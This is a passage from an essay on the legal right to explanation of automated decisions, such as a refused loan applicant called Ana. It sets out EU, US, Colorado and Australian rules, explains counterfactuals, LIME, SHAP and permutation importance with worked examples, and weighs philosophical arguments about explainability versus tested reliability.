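When people can start using Article 86 is less certain. Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU amended it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and the law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the rules for high-risk systems in fields such as employment and essential services will now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a separate part of the Act, on remedies, so a rejected job applicant could argue that it already applies. The employer could reply that it can't apply before the rules that classify the system as high-risk.

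Borrowers can rely on a more specific law, Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive. It applies whenever the assessment of a borrower "involves" automated processing of personal data, a much lower threshold than "solely". Borrowers can request a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also express their views and ask the lender to review the decision. Member states must apply these rules from 20 November 2026. Because Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, Górski concludes that it will not apply to consumer credit scoring.

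### The United States and Australia

American credit applicants had a right to reasons long before machine learning became common. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, an applicant who is refused credit can obtain the specific, principal reasons. The lender must name what counted against the applicant, such as missed payments, and can't just cite the failure to reach a qualifying score. It doesn't have to say what would have changed the result.

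The federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, explained in circulars in 2022 and 2023 how this duty applies to complex models. It said that a lender could not use its algorithm's complexity as an excuse, or choose the closest item on a standard checklist if that was not the real reason. The Bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The statute and the regulation remain in force, so lenders must still give specific reasons, but they no longer have the Bureau's guidance on what that requires when they can't fully understand their own model.

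No comparable federal duty covers most other decisions, but some states have begun to legislate. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before its main duties had taken effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official summary of the new law, SB 26-189, lists education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits among the decisions covered. From 1 January 2027, deployers must tell people when they are interacting with automated decision-making technology. After an adverse decision, deployers have 30 days to describe in plain language the role the technology played. People can correct false data and ask for meaningful human review, but the law gives them no new right to sue. Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* adds that the notice after an adverse decision must include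 a simple way to request more information about the system and the data it used.

A description of the technology's role could fall far short of an explanation. For example, "Our software scored your application and a member of staff reviewed the score" gives Ana no reason for the decision. How much more deployers must say will depend on rules that the state's attorney general must adopt by the same January date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the law.

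Australia's new duty would do even less for Ana. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must say in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect people. They must also say what kinds of decisions these are. These policies are public, but few people read them, and the duty doesn't entitle anyone to the reasons for a particular refusal.

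### Counterfactual explanations

The Court's suggestion that companies could say how different data would have changed the result matches a proposal by Wachter, Mittelstadt and the computer scientist Chris Russell. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018), they argued that a person could learn something useful about a decision without understanding the model. The organisation would only have to give her a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to her data that would have led to a different result. They hoped this would help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better result next time, while revealing little of the organisation's formula.

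A computer can find such a change by searching for inputs that are as close as possible to Ana's but produce a passing score. Let x stand for her actual inputs, x′ for a set of altered inputs, f for the model and y′ for the target, here a score of 60. The program looks for the x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is a penalty for missing the target, weighted by λ (lambda), and the second is the distance between the altered inputs and the real ones. When λ is small, the program does best by leaving Ana's inputs unchanged and accepting a failing score, so it raises λ and searches again until the score is close enough to 60. The squared first term also penalises scores above the target, so a lender with a pass mark would set the penalty to zero for any score of 60 or more.

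The distance needs a common scale, since a thousand of income and a missed payment are not comparable. Wachter and her colleagues divide each change by how much that input typically varies among the people in the data:

d(x, x′) = sum over all inputs of (size of the change ÷ typical variation)

They measure typical variation with the median absolute deviation, which is the middle value of people's distances from the median. Suppose this is 12 for income, 4 for debt and 1 for missed payments among the lender's past applicants. Ana has an income of 30, a debt of 12 and two missed payments, and she needs 12 more points.

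| What would have been different | Score | Distance from Ana's real inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 42 | 60 | 12 ÷ 12 = 1 |
| One missed payment and an income of 32 | 60 | 1 ÷ 1 + 2 ÷ 12 = 1.17 |
| No missed payments | 68 | 2 ÷ 1 = 2 |
| No debt | 60 | 12 ÷ 4 = 3 |

The program would return the first row, and the lender would write to Ana that it would have approved her with an income of 42. This is true, and she could use it to plan. But if the bank recorded the missed payments by mistake, it would be more useful for her to hear that she would have been approved with no missed payments. Wachter and her colleagues recommended giving people several counterfactuals because a single one may not suit what they want to do.

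The ranking also depends on the scale. If incomes among past applicants typically varied by only 5, an income of 42 would be at a distance of 2.4, and the closest change would be one missed payment and an income of 32, at 1.4, even though Ana and the model were the same. Sovrano and colleagues note that counterfactual methods depend heavily on how they measure distance and on assumptions about which inputs can change independently. Ana might, for instance, have to borrow for a car to reach the better-paid job. A lender that can choose the scale has some control over which reasons people hear. It is also disputed whether counterfactuals give people enough to contest a decision.

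Vredenburgh distinguishes her proposal from this one. A counterfactual describes what would have changed the model's output, whereas she wants people to learn what causes the outcome the institution cares about, here repaying a loan. If Ana moves her debt to a cousin, she satisfies the counterfactual without becoming more likely to repay. Advice about what helps borrowers repay would be harder to exploit in that way. It would also be harder to produce, because a model trained on past loans may have found only correlations, so the lender would need research into the causes of default.

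### Explanation or justification

Górski thinks much of this effort is misdirected. Engineers developed explanation methods to find faults in models, and he argues that their output is of little use to a consumer. He cites studies in which lawyers saw texts with highlights on the fragments that had most influenced a model, and did not know what to make of them. Tax lawyers found such explanations completely unlike anything they normally worked with. Górski says the right to explanation is a "regulatory fiction" if a bank can meet its legal duty by sending out this kind of material.

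His alternative borrows from the philosophy of science the distinction between how someone arrives at a conclusion (the context of discovery) and the reasons that support it (the context of justification). We expect a judge to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument from them to the result, not to report her mood or which of her neurons fired. We would not accept a judgment that said only that an expert witness had decided the matter, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet the same standard. A letter to Ana would state what the lender believes about her finances, cite its lending policy and the terms of the loan, and argue from these to the refusal. It would also explain why missed payments matter, which a counterfactual does not.

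The studies Górski cites tested lawyers reading marked-up text, and an applicant who learns that an income of 42 would have been enough is in a different position. Górski himself describes methods that tell people what they could do to reverse a decision. The Court of Justice has also ruled out the worst practice he describes, sending people formulas they can't use. But he is right that an accurate list of inputs and weights gives no reason to think the weights are fair. Vredenburgh agrees with him on this point, and her normative explanations have to include the reasons for a rule.

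Defenders of the right can object to replacing explanation with justification. Suppose Ana's lender sends her a well-argued letter about her income and missed payments, but its model had marked her down for her postcode. The letter might show that the lender was entitled to refuse her, but it would give a false account of why it did. Lazar calls this a "mere justification" and argues that it can't make power legitimate, because people need to know how the powerful reached a decision as well as whether it was permissible. He adds that explanations matter most when a decision was not justified, and an organisation in that position has an incentive to write a persuasive letter.

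Górski's comparison with judges is less of a problem for this reply than it might seem, because Lazar largely rejects the idea that we never really know why people decide as they do. He adds that institutions can explain their decisions without analysing anyone's private motives, by showing what procedure they followed, what evidence they used and whether they treated like cases alike. He asks the same of institutions that use AI. Current law also seems to require more than a justification, since the Court of Justice of the European Union told companies to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied".

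The difference will matter more if lenders automate the letters. Górski suggests that a language model could write the justification from the case file and the output of technical explanation methods, and he is working on a layer of logical rules to guard against invented facts. Such rules could keep the letter consistent with the lender's policy, but Ana would still depend on the technical explanation to know whether the letter also accurately described how the model produced the refusal.

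## The view that complex models can be explained after the fact

A lender's most accurate model may be one that nobody can interpret. Many researchers think the lender should use it anyway and rely on a separate method to work out why it gave each output. On this view, the lender can have both accurate decisions and explanations for them.

### The case for keeping the complex model

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) gave an early and full statement of this position in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*. They argue that people can take in only so much at once, and that a model simple enough to stay within that limit will miss patterns in the data. Their example is a program that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. The vocabulary alone is too large for a short list of rules, and words also change each other's meaning, as in "This is not bad". They would rather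 let the model be as complicated as the task requires and study it as a black box, by feeding it inputs and recording the outputs. A method that needs only inputs and outputs is model-agnostic, which means it works on any model.

Ribeiro and colleagues see other advantages in keeping the explanation separate from the model. They note that some people want more detail than others, and mention one case in which 41 rules were overwhelming and another in which a user patiently analysed 29,050. A lender with a separate method can change the length and form of its explanations without changing the model. It can also switch to a better model while its loan officers keep reading the same kind of explanation, and compare two very different models by explaining both in the same way.

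*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM, 2019) describes how a bank could explain the same complex model to different people after the fact. A loan officer checking a recommendation to approve someone sees similar applicants whom the bank also approved. A refused applicant sees a few factors that he could change. An executive interested in the model's general behaviour sees a simpler model that imitates it. The bank can provide all three explanations without changing its existing process.

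Supporters also argue that simple models can mislead. For *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), Lundberg, Erion and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. They trained a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs as Ana's scorecard does, and a more complex model made of many decision trees. When the effect of body mass index was curved, the linear model could not represent it and partly compensated by giving weight to irrelevant inputs. Anyone who read those weights would have got a false idea of what affected the outcome. The weights would still have described the model accurately, though, which is what a person refused by it needs to know.

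Some financial regulators may be open to the argument. In *Managing explanations*, a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) suggest that regulators may have to accept a trade-off between explainability and performance. Banks could then use complex models that perform better but are hard to explain, provided they manage the risks and have adequate safeguards. The researchers are more cautious about models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, and suggest that regulators could restrict complex ones to certain kinds of risk or set a minimum for their results. Their views are not necessarily those of the Bank.

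Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a black box may be unacceptable where the law or ethics requires an exact explanation, and that a readable model may be preferable if it is just as accurate. So their disagreement with people who want readable models is partly about how often those conditions hold.

### LIME

The same three researchers introduced one of the best-known explanation methods in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They called it LIME, for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It rests on the idea that a simple formula may describe a complex model well enough in the neighbourhood of one case, even if no simple formula describes it everywhere. The procedure has four steps:

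1. Make many altered copies of the case. For a text, this means deleting words at random, and for a photograph, greying out patches. For Ana, it would mean changing her income, debt and missed payments.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original.
4. Fit a simple model to these outputs, so that errors on the nearest copies count most. The weights of the simple model are the explanation.

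If f is the lender's model and g is a candidate for the simple one, LIME looks for the g that makes this sum as small as possible:

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

L measures how badly g imitates f near Ana. For each altered copy z, the program squares the difference between the two outputs and multiplies it by the nearness weight π(z), and L is the total:

L = sum over all copies z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Ω (omega) is a penalty for complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues ruled out any explanation with more than a set number of words. The nearness weight shrinks with distance, and whoever runs LIME sets the size of the neighbourhood by choosing how fast the weight shrinks.

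That decision can change the explanation. Suppose Ana's lender has a new model that works like the old scorecard but deducts a further 12 points from anyone with a debt above 10 thousand and at least two missed payments. Ana meets both conditions, so her score falls from 48 to 36. A person could still read this model and check the methods by hand. Copies of Ana with debts of 11, 12 and 13 thousand, but otherwise identical, score 37, 36 and 35, and a line through these points falls by one point per thousand of debt. With debts of 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 thousand, the copies score 52, 50, 36, 34 and 32. If all five count equally, the best-fitting line falls by 2.8 points per thousand.

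Although each line is the best available for its neighbourhood, Ana could not learn from either that there is a sudden drop just above 10, and that she could gain 14 points by paying off only 2 thousand. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful explanation of this simple form. They suggested measuring how well the simple model fits the altered copies and showing the user the result.

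### SHAP and Shapley values

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) takes its method from game theory. The original problem is how to divide a payoff among players who earned it together, according to what each contributed. This is difficult because a player's contribution can depend on who else has joined. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed letting the players join one at a time, recording how much the payoff changes as each one joins, and averaging over every possible order. These averages are now called Shapley values. In the paper's method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), the players are the model's inputs and the payoff is its output.

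To explain Ana's score, we start from the reference applicant, who has an income of 40, a debt of 10 and no missed payments. The new model gives this applicant 80, as the old one did. We then replace these values with Ana's one at a time until the score reaches 36. Her income lowers the score by 10 points whenever we put it in. Her debt lowers it by 2 points and her missed payments by 20, but whichever of these two goes in second also triggers the extra deduction of 12 points. The drop is therefore 14 points for the debt if it goes in second, or 32 for the missed payments if they do.

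| Order in which Ana's values go in | Income | Debt | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, missed payments | −10 | −2 | −32 |
| Income, missed payments, debt | −10 | −14 | −20 |
| Debt, income, missed payments | −10 | −2 | −32 |
| Debt, missed payments, income | −10 | −2 | −32 |
| Missed payments, income, debt | −10 | −14 | −20 |
| Missed payments, debt, income | −10 | −14 | −20 |
| Average | −10 | −8 | −26 |

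The general formula for the share φ (phi) of input i does the same averaging without listing the orders:

φᵢ = sum over all sets S of the other inputs of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set S. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have Ana's values and the rest have the reference applicant's. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which the inputs in S, and no others, go in before i.

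Lundberg and Lee defend this formula mainly by proving that it is the only way of giving each input a single share that has three properties. Local accuracy means that the shares account for the whole output: 80 − 10 − 8 − 26 = 36. Missingness means that an input absent from the case gets no share. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input adds at least as much to the output as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share does not fall. Likewise, if an input always takes away at least as much as before, the deduction attributed to it does not shrink. The lender's new rule never deducts less for debt than the old one and sometimes deducts more, so the deduction attributed to debt could not have shrunk, and it rose from 2 points to 8.

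*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) sets out the slightly different list that game theorists usually start from. The list includes symmetry, which requires two inputs that play the same part to get the same share. This is why the method assigns 6 of the extra 12 points to debt and 6 to missed payments. The lender deducts those 12 points only when both conditions hold, so there is no further fact about which one is really responsible. Splitting the deduction equally is a reasonable convention, but Ana shouldn't read it as a finding about the model.

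Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME produces Shapley values if it uses a particular set of nearness weights and no penalty for complexity. With LIME's usual weights, which its designers chose by rule of thumb, the shares may not add up to the output or may violate consistency.

The drawback of Shapley values is that they take a lot of computation. The number of possible combinations grows from 8 with three inputs to more than a billion with 30. Programs therefore usually estimate the shares from a sample of combinations, or use a shortcut for one type of model. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues found a fast, exact shortcut for models made of decision trees, which they describe as the most popular non-linear models. They calculated that without it, basic explanations for their data on kidney patients would have taken almost two days of processor time.

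### Two correct explanations of one refusal

Under the old scorecard, Ana's income stopped counting against her once the lender compared her with a borderline applicant (income 30, debt 10, one missed payment), who scores exactly 60. The same happens under the new model.

| Input | Share when the reference scores 80 | Share when the reference scores 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −10 | 0 |
| Debt | −8 | −8 |
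| Missed payments | −26 | −16 |
| Total | −44 | −24 |

Both columns are correct, but one explains why the result is 36 and not 80, and the other explains why it is 36 and not 60. A lender that chooses the reference value therefore also chooses which difference is explained.

The second question seems better for someone who wants to know why she fell short of the pass mark, but the answer still wouldn't show Ana what to do. Her income gets a share of zero, even though she would pass if it rose to 54. Clearing her debt would gain her 24 points, but its share is 8 because the shares compare her debt of 12 with a debt of 10, not with no debt.

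The same effect appears with real loan data. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) trained a model on data from the American company Lending Club to predict which borrowers would default. The model gave one high-income applicant a risk score of 0.28, too high for approval. When the applicant was compared with all applicants, the number of recently opened accounts explained most of the score, while credit rating, income and debt-to-income ratio had shares of about zero. When the applicant was compared only with accepted applicants, recently opened accounts still had the largest share, but the other three inputs had shares of 0.02 to 0.03. Someone who saw only the first explanation would have thought that those three inputs had nothing to do with the refusal.

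SHAP programs commonly compare the output for one case with the average output over a large group. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that no case may have that average output, so the explanation may not compare Ana with any real person. Averaging can also hide a feature's influence. When Merrick and Taly explained a prediction of how many bicycles people would rent in a certain hour, the average share for the time of day was tiny, even though time of day had the largest share in over 60% of the individual comparisons. It raised the prediction relative to some hours and lowered it relative to others, so the effects mostly cancelled out.

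*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that a neutral reference may not exist. It is hard to say, for example, what a neutral income would be. Merrick and Taly recommend choosing a reference that suits the question. If a program gives a student's essay a B+, for instance, the essay should be compared for the student with those that received an A−, the next grade up, and not with every essay. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) automates a similar choice by using counterfactual cases as the references.

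A second choice is how to treat an absent input. Merrick and Taly illustrate it with a model that recommends people for jobs with a removal company. The model recommends every man and no woman, and ignores whether they are good at lifting. In the made-up data, all the good lifters are men. One version of SHAP estimates the model's output from people who share the values already put in. If the only value put in is that an applicant lifts well, all those people are men, so the estimate is that the applicant will be recommended. This version therefore divides the credit equally between being male and lifting well, even though the model never uses lifting. An auditor who relied on this explanation would underestimate how much the model discriminates. Another version ignores such links when it fills in the absent inputs, and gives lifting no credit.

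Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the variety of Shapley values makes the uniqueness proof meaningless. That seems slightly too strong, but the proof determines how to divide a gap only after somebody has chosen which gap to divide and how to treat absent inputs. This matters legally because, according to Merrick and Taly, some researchers had speculated that Shapley values might be the only method that satisfies the GDPR. A rule requiring lenders to use SHAP would leave both choices to the lender. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for researchers to report how they obtained the attributions they publish.

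### Describing the whole model

Four methods of global explanation are common, and they measure different things.

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on an input. The lender takes past cases with known outcomes and counts the model's errors. It then shuffles one column, say missed payments, so that each borrower gets somebody else's number, and counts again:

importance of input j = sum over all borrowers of (error with j shuffled − error with the true j)

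If the errors hardly increase, the model could do without that input. The result doesn't show whether more missed payments raise or lower the score. Permutation importance can also miss inputs that the model uses but that don't improve its predictions. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) trained a model on 20 inputs that were pure noise. Because it had few training cases, the model picked up accidental patterns. Permutation importance on new data rated every input as irrelevant because none improved the predictions, while SHAP values showed which inputs the model's outputs depended on. A permutation importance of zero for gender therefore doesn't show an auditor that the model ignores gender.

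A low figure also does not prove that an input is unrelated to default. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) shows that models that perform similarly well can rely on the same input to different degrees, and proposes reporting the whole range.

Averaged SHAP values fill the gap that Molnar and colleagues found. The lender calculates the shares for every applicant, ignores the signs, and averages the sizes for each input. This shows which inputs move the scores most, whether or not those inputs make the scores more accurate. An average can still hide an input that matters a lot to a few people. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues combined explanations for individuals in a study of 14,407 people and found factors that rarely applied but had a large effect on the predicted risk of death.

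To see the direction of an effect, a lender can use partial dependence. It sets everybody's debt to the same amount, leaves their other inputs alone, and averages the scores, then repeats this for other amounts and plots the results:

partial dependence at debt d = average over all applicants of the score when their debt is d

Suppose a quarter of the applicants to Ana's lender have at least two missed payments. When everyone's debt goes from 10 to 11, the average score falls by 4 points: 1 for the extra debt, plus a quarter of the 12-point deduction. But three quarters of the applicants lose 1 point and the rest lose 13, so no applicant loses 4. Plotting a separate line for each applicant, known as an individual conditional expectation plot, would show the two groups, though the chart becomes unreadable with thousands of applicants.

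Shuffling a column or setting everyone to the same value can also create people who could not exist. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, describe a model that includes both gender and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men, and since the training data contained none, the model's outputs for them are little more than guesses. They tested how much this matters using simulated data with ten inputs whose true effects they knew. Two of the inputs were strongly correlated, and permutation importance for random forests and neural networks ranked these two above three others with the same effect, and often above one whose effect was 20% larger. A linear model gave the right ranking.

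Their remedies include retraining the model without the input and shuffling only among similar cases. Molnar and colleagues add that impossible cases can be acceptable if the aim is to learn how a model reacts to unusual inputs. SHAP has the same problem whenever it mixes one person's values with another's. The version of SHAP that avoids unrealistic mixtures is the one that gave credit for lifting, so no way of handling correlated inputs works for every purpose.

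The last method is a surrogate model, a simple model trained to reproduce the outputs of the complex one. Arya and colleagues would show the bank executive this kind of model. It gives a complete account that a person can read, and the lender can check how often the two models agree. But Ribeiro and colleagues warn that such imitations are often either too complicated to understand or too simple to represent the original. If Ana's lender used its old type of scorecard as the surrogate, the scorecard could not represent a deduction that depends on two inputs together. The best fit would spread the deduction over many applicants, and would tend to be least accurate for people who meet both conditions, as Ana does. An executive might reasonably accept that error, but the lender shouldn't use the surrogate to explain why it refused Ana.

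### What people use, and what for

Researchers have proposed many methods, but only a few are widely used. Sovrano and colleagues examined 30 recent surveys, which together cover more than 100 methods, and about 91% of these methods appear in fewer than ten of the surveys. *XAI-Arena* (2026) chose five as widely used in practice: SHAP, LIME, partial dependence, permutation importance, and DiCE, a program for finding counterfactuals. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) reports that people often consider SHAP the "gold standard" for explaining individual predictions, but warns that the results can be unstable for patients close to a decision boundary.

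*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026), a paper from the American consumer finance company Credit Karma, names SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients as the most widely used attribution methods. Integrated Gradients adds up how steeply the output changes along a straight path from the reference to the case, so it suits neural networks but not decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps. Katakam says that people usually choose among these methods by convention, because real data offer no correct explanation to check the results against.

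In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten clinicians reviewed three patient cases and rated several kinds of explanation. Charts of SHAP values for the whole model averaged 4.5 out of 5, and LIME averaged 3.1. One clinician called LIME too technical for routine use without extra support. The group was very small, and the ratings don't measure whether the charts improved anyone's decisions.

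The best-supported use of after-the-fact explanations is finding faults, particularly leaks. A leak happens when the training data contain information that will not be available, or will not mean the same thing, once the model is in use. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical model trained on data in which the patient's identification number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. Such a model does very well in tests because the test cases contain the same leak. In lending, the leak might come from a field that staff fill in only after a borrower has defaulted. Either leak would be hard to spot in the raw data but would stand out at the top of a list of reasons for the model's prediction.

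Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar fault in a program that sorted messages from online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and was right on 94% of messages held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. On a new collection of websites about the two subjects, the program was right only 57.3% of the time. After the researchers removed many of the misleading words and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 88.6% on the original messages but rose to 69.0% on the websites. People recruited online who had no expertise in machine learning could generally tell from the explanations which version would work better, even though the other version had scored higher on the original messages.

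In another experiment, they deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to recognise snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning, and 10 of the students trusted it. After the students saw which parts of the pictures had influenced the predictions, only 3 trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

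In all of these cases, the fault was easy to recognise once somebody pointed to it, because a patient's number clearly doesn't cause disease and snow doesn't make an animal a wolf. It would be harder to notice that a lender's model used time at the current address as a stand-in for age or nationality, because time at an address looks like a sensible thing for a lender to consider. An explanation could accurately list that factor and a reviewer could still approve the model.

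## The view that tested performance matters more than explanation

A reviewer may approve a lending model because its reasons look sensible, even though the lender's records would show that it wrongly refuses people from one district far more often than people from another. Some philosophers conclude that organisations should put less effort into explaining complex models and more into testing them. They give several arguments for this view, some much stronger than others.

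### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine already relies on treatments nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors have also sometimes relied on mistaken theories. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, and it took a series of clinical trials to show that they were wrong.

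London concludes that a medical AI system's accuracy, compared with the alternatives, matters more than whether doctors can explain it. If a hospital chose a less accurate model because its staff could read it, some patients' illnesses would go undetected. Unless other benefits make up for that, a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice", in a line quoted by Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. (Whether readable models really are less accurate is a separate dispute.)

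Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, objects that a drug is a treatment, whereas a model helps decide which treatment to give. A doctor who can't explain how lithium works can still explain why she prescribed it, by pointing to the patient's symptoms and to trials on similar patients. London could answer that "this model was usually right in trials" is as good a reason as "this drug usually worked in trials". That seems correct, but the doctor can also point to her diagnosis, which a colleague can check. In Ana's case, the lender's evidence that its model predicts defaults is like the drug trial, and the claim that she missed two payments is like the diagnosis.

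Testing also finds a fault only if the test cases expose it. The program that sorted messages about Christianity and atheism did far better in its tests than on new websites, and LIME revealed why. London would limit each system to tasks for which it has been tested on realistic data. A lender that has tested its model only on small loans, for example, shouldn't use it for mortgages. This is sensible, but people who don't know what a model relies on may not know which tests to run. Grote treats this problem as one of the two main reasons to worry about opacity in medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*. Opacity can make it harder to ensure that a model generalises, and it can also make it harder for doctors and machines to make good decisions together.

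### Reliability as a reason to believe a result

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, ask what entitles a doctor to believe the output of a black box. They answer with a version of reliabilism, a theory of knowledge on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that is usually right, even if the believer can't explain the process. People trust their eyesight on this basis without knowing how a retina works. In their example, a system calculates chemotherapy doses, and hospital staff are justified in believing that a dose is correct if the system reliably produces correct doses.

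Supporters of this view mean more by reliability than a high test score. They think developers should compare the outputs with known solutions and experimental data, and check that the results are not an accident of how they built the model. The record of successes and failures with such systems also counts, as does expert judgement. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, gives the example of a system that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well in a technical test but still not count as reliable, because expert knowledge suggests that facial structure is a poor guide to criminality.

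That safeguard works only if the experts know what the model bases its output on. This is fairly obvious with photographs of faces, but with a neural network that takes in hundreds of facts about a borrower, they may need an explanation method to find out. Durán and Jongsma partly accept this. They add transparency to their list of signs of reliability and at one point call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliabilism does not require it. In *Response to our reviewers*, they write that one of their critics' most common worries was the use of reliabilism as an alternative to transparency.

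They also argue that explanation methods only move the problem. If the lender uses a second program to explain its model, Ana needs a reason to believe the second program, and a third would raise the same question. Buijsman replies that many explanation methods are not black boxes themselves, and that some of their output is plainly correct. If the output is that Ana would pass with an income of 54, the lender can enter 54 and see whether she passes. This stops the regress, though it doesn't make the whole model understandable.

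Durán and Jongsma do not think that a justified belief settles what to do. Suppose an algorithm reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Even if they all believe the algorithm, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. Their reply starts from this difference between believing a result and being justified in acting on it. Similarly, even a perfect estimate of Ana's risk of default wouldn't show that 60 is the right pass mark, so her lender needs separate reasons for that.

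### Pursuing the aims of explanation directly

Maya Krishnan went further in 2020 and questioned whether there is a black box problem at all. According to *Against Interpretability*, Pedeferri's (2021) summary of Krishnan's paper of the same name, Krishnan mainly objects that words such as "interpretable" are too unclear to apply to algorithms, and that people want interpretability only as a means to other things, such as fairness. Krishnan would rather pursue those things directly, by whatever methods work. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* reaches a similar view from the philosophy of explanation. It holds that what people hope to get from explanations is difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging these systems by their outcomes.

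Buijsman lists three aims that Krishnan considers. Krishnan appeals to reliability to justify believing an output, as Durán and Jongsma do. To prevent discrimination, an auditor can compare outcomes across groups, and developers can correct a bias without understanding the model's inner workings. When a person disagrees with a model's output, Krishnan thinks it is enough to know which features the model used.

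The argument about discrimination is the best of these. In Merrick and Taly's example of an imaginary removal company, one version of SHAP partly hid the model's discrimination, which a simple count of recommendations by sex would have exposed. Such counts have limits, since an auditor can compare only groups that somebody has recorded and thought to compare, and a gap between two groups doesn't show what caused it.

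Krishnan's answer on disagreements is weaker. If a loan officer knows that Ana has just started a better-paid job and the model has only her old income, he can see from a list of inputs why he should overrule it. But if he and the model have considered the same facts, he can't tell from the list which of them has misjudged her. Buijsman is sceptical for another reason. In experiments, people used AI advice little or no better when they could see how important each input was.

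The list also leaves out the aim that matters most to Vredenburgh, that people can present their interests and correct mistakes about themselves. Reliable scores and equal outcomes across groups would not let Ana do either.

### Robbins's catch-22

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, accepts that some decisions need an explanation, but thinks it is a mistake to demand one from every AI system. For him, the need depends on the decision and the harm it could do. A child has to explain why she hit her brother, for example, but not why she suddenly started to dance. A rule that all AI must be explainable would also exclude some valuable systems. He gives the example of a system that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It detects them 30 seconds sooner than human operators on average, with an accuracy of 93% compared with their 73%.

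Robbins says this system can't cause harm because, at worst, it misses a case that the operator would have missed anyway. In a footnote, he mentions the concern that operators may come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the system reports one. If that happened, the system could lead to deaths, and only data from its actual use would show whether it had.

Refusing somebody a loan, by contrast, does need an explanation, and Robbins sees a catch-22 in such cases. An explanation is useful only if somebody can tell whether its reasons are acceptable. But if the lender already knows which reasons are acceptable, Robbins argues, it can write them into an ordinary program and doesn't need machine learning. He concludes that nobody should use machine learning for decisions that require an explanation.

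Buijsman answers that people can often recognise good reasons without being able to write down the rules. Most of us can tell whether somebody is driving well, but could not turn that knowledge into a program. A simpler answer is that a lender may know it is fair to consider missed payments but not height, without knowing whether each missed payment should lower a score by five points or ten. It can learn the number from past loans and still reject any model that uses height. So the catch-22 fails. Robbins may still be right about black boxes, however, because a lender can also learn the weights of a scorecard that everyone can read.

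Robbins would give the explanation to the loan officer, since an applicant can't judge whether her debt-to-income ratio is high enough to justify a refusal. But the applicant can tell whether the lender has her debt right, which the officer often can't.

### The double standard

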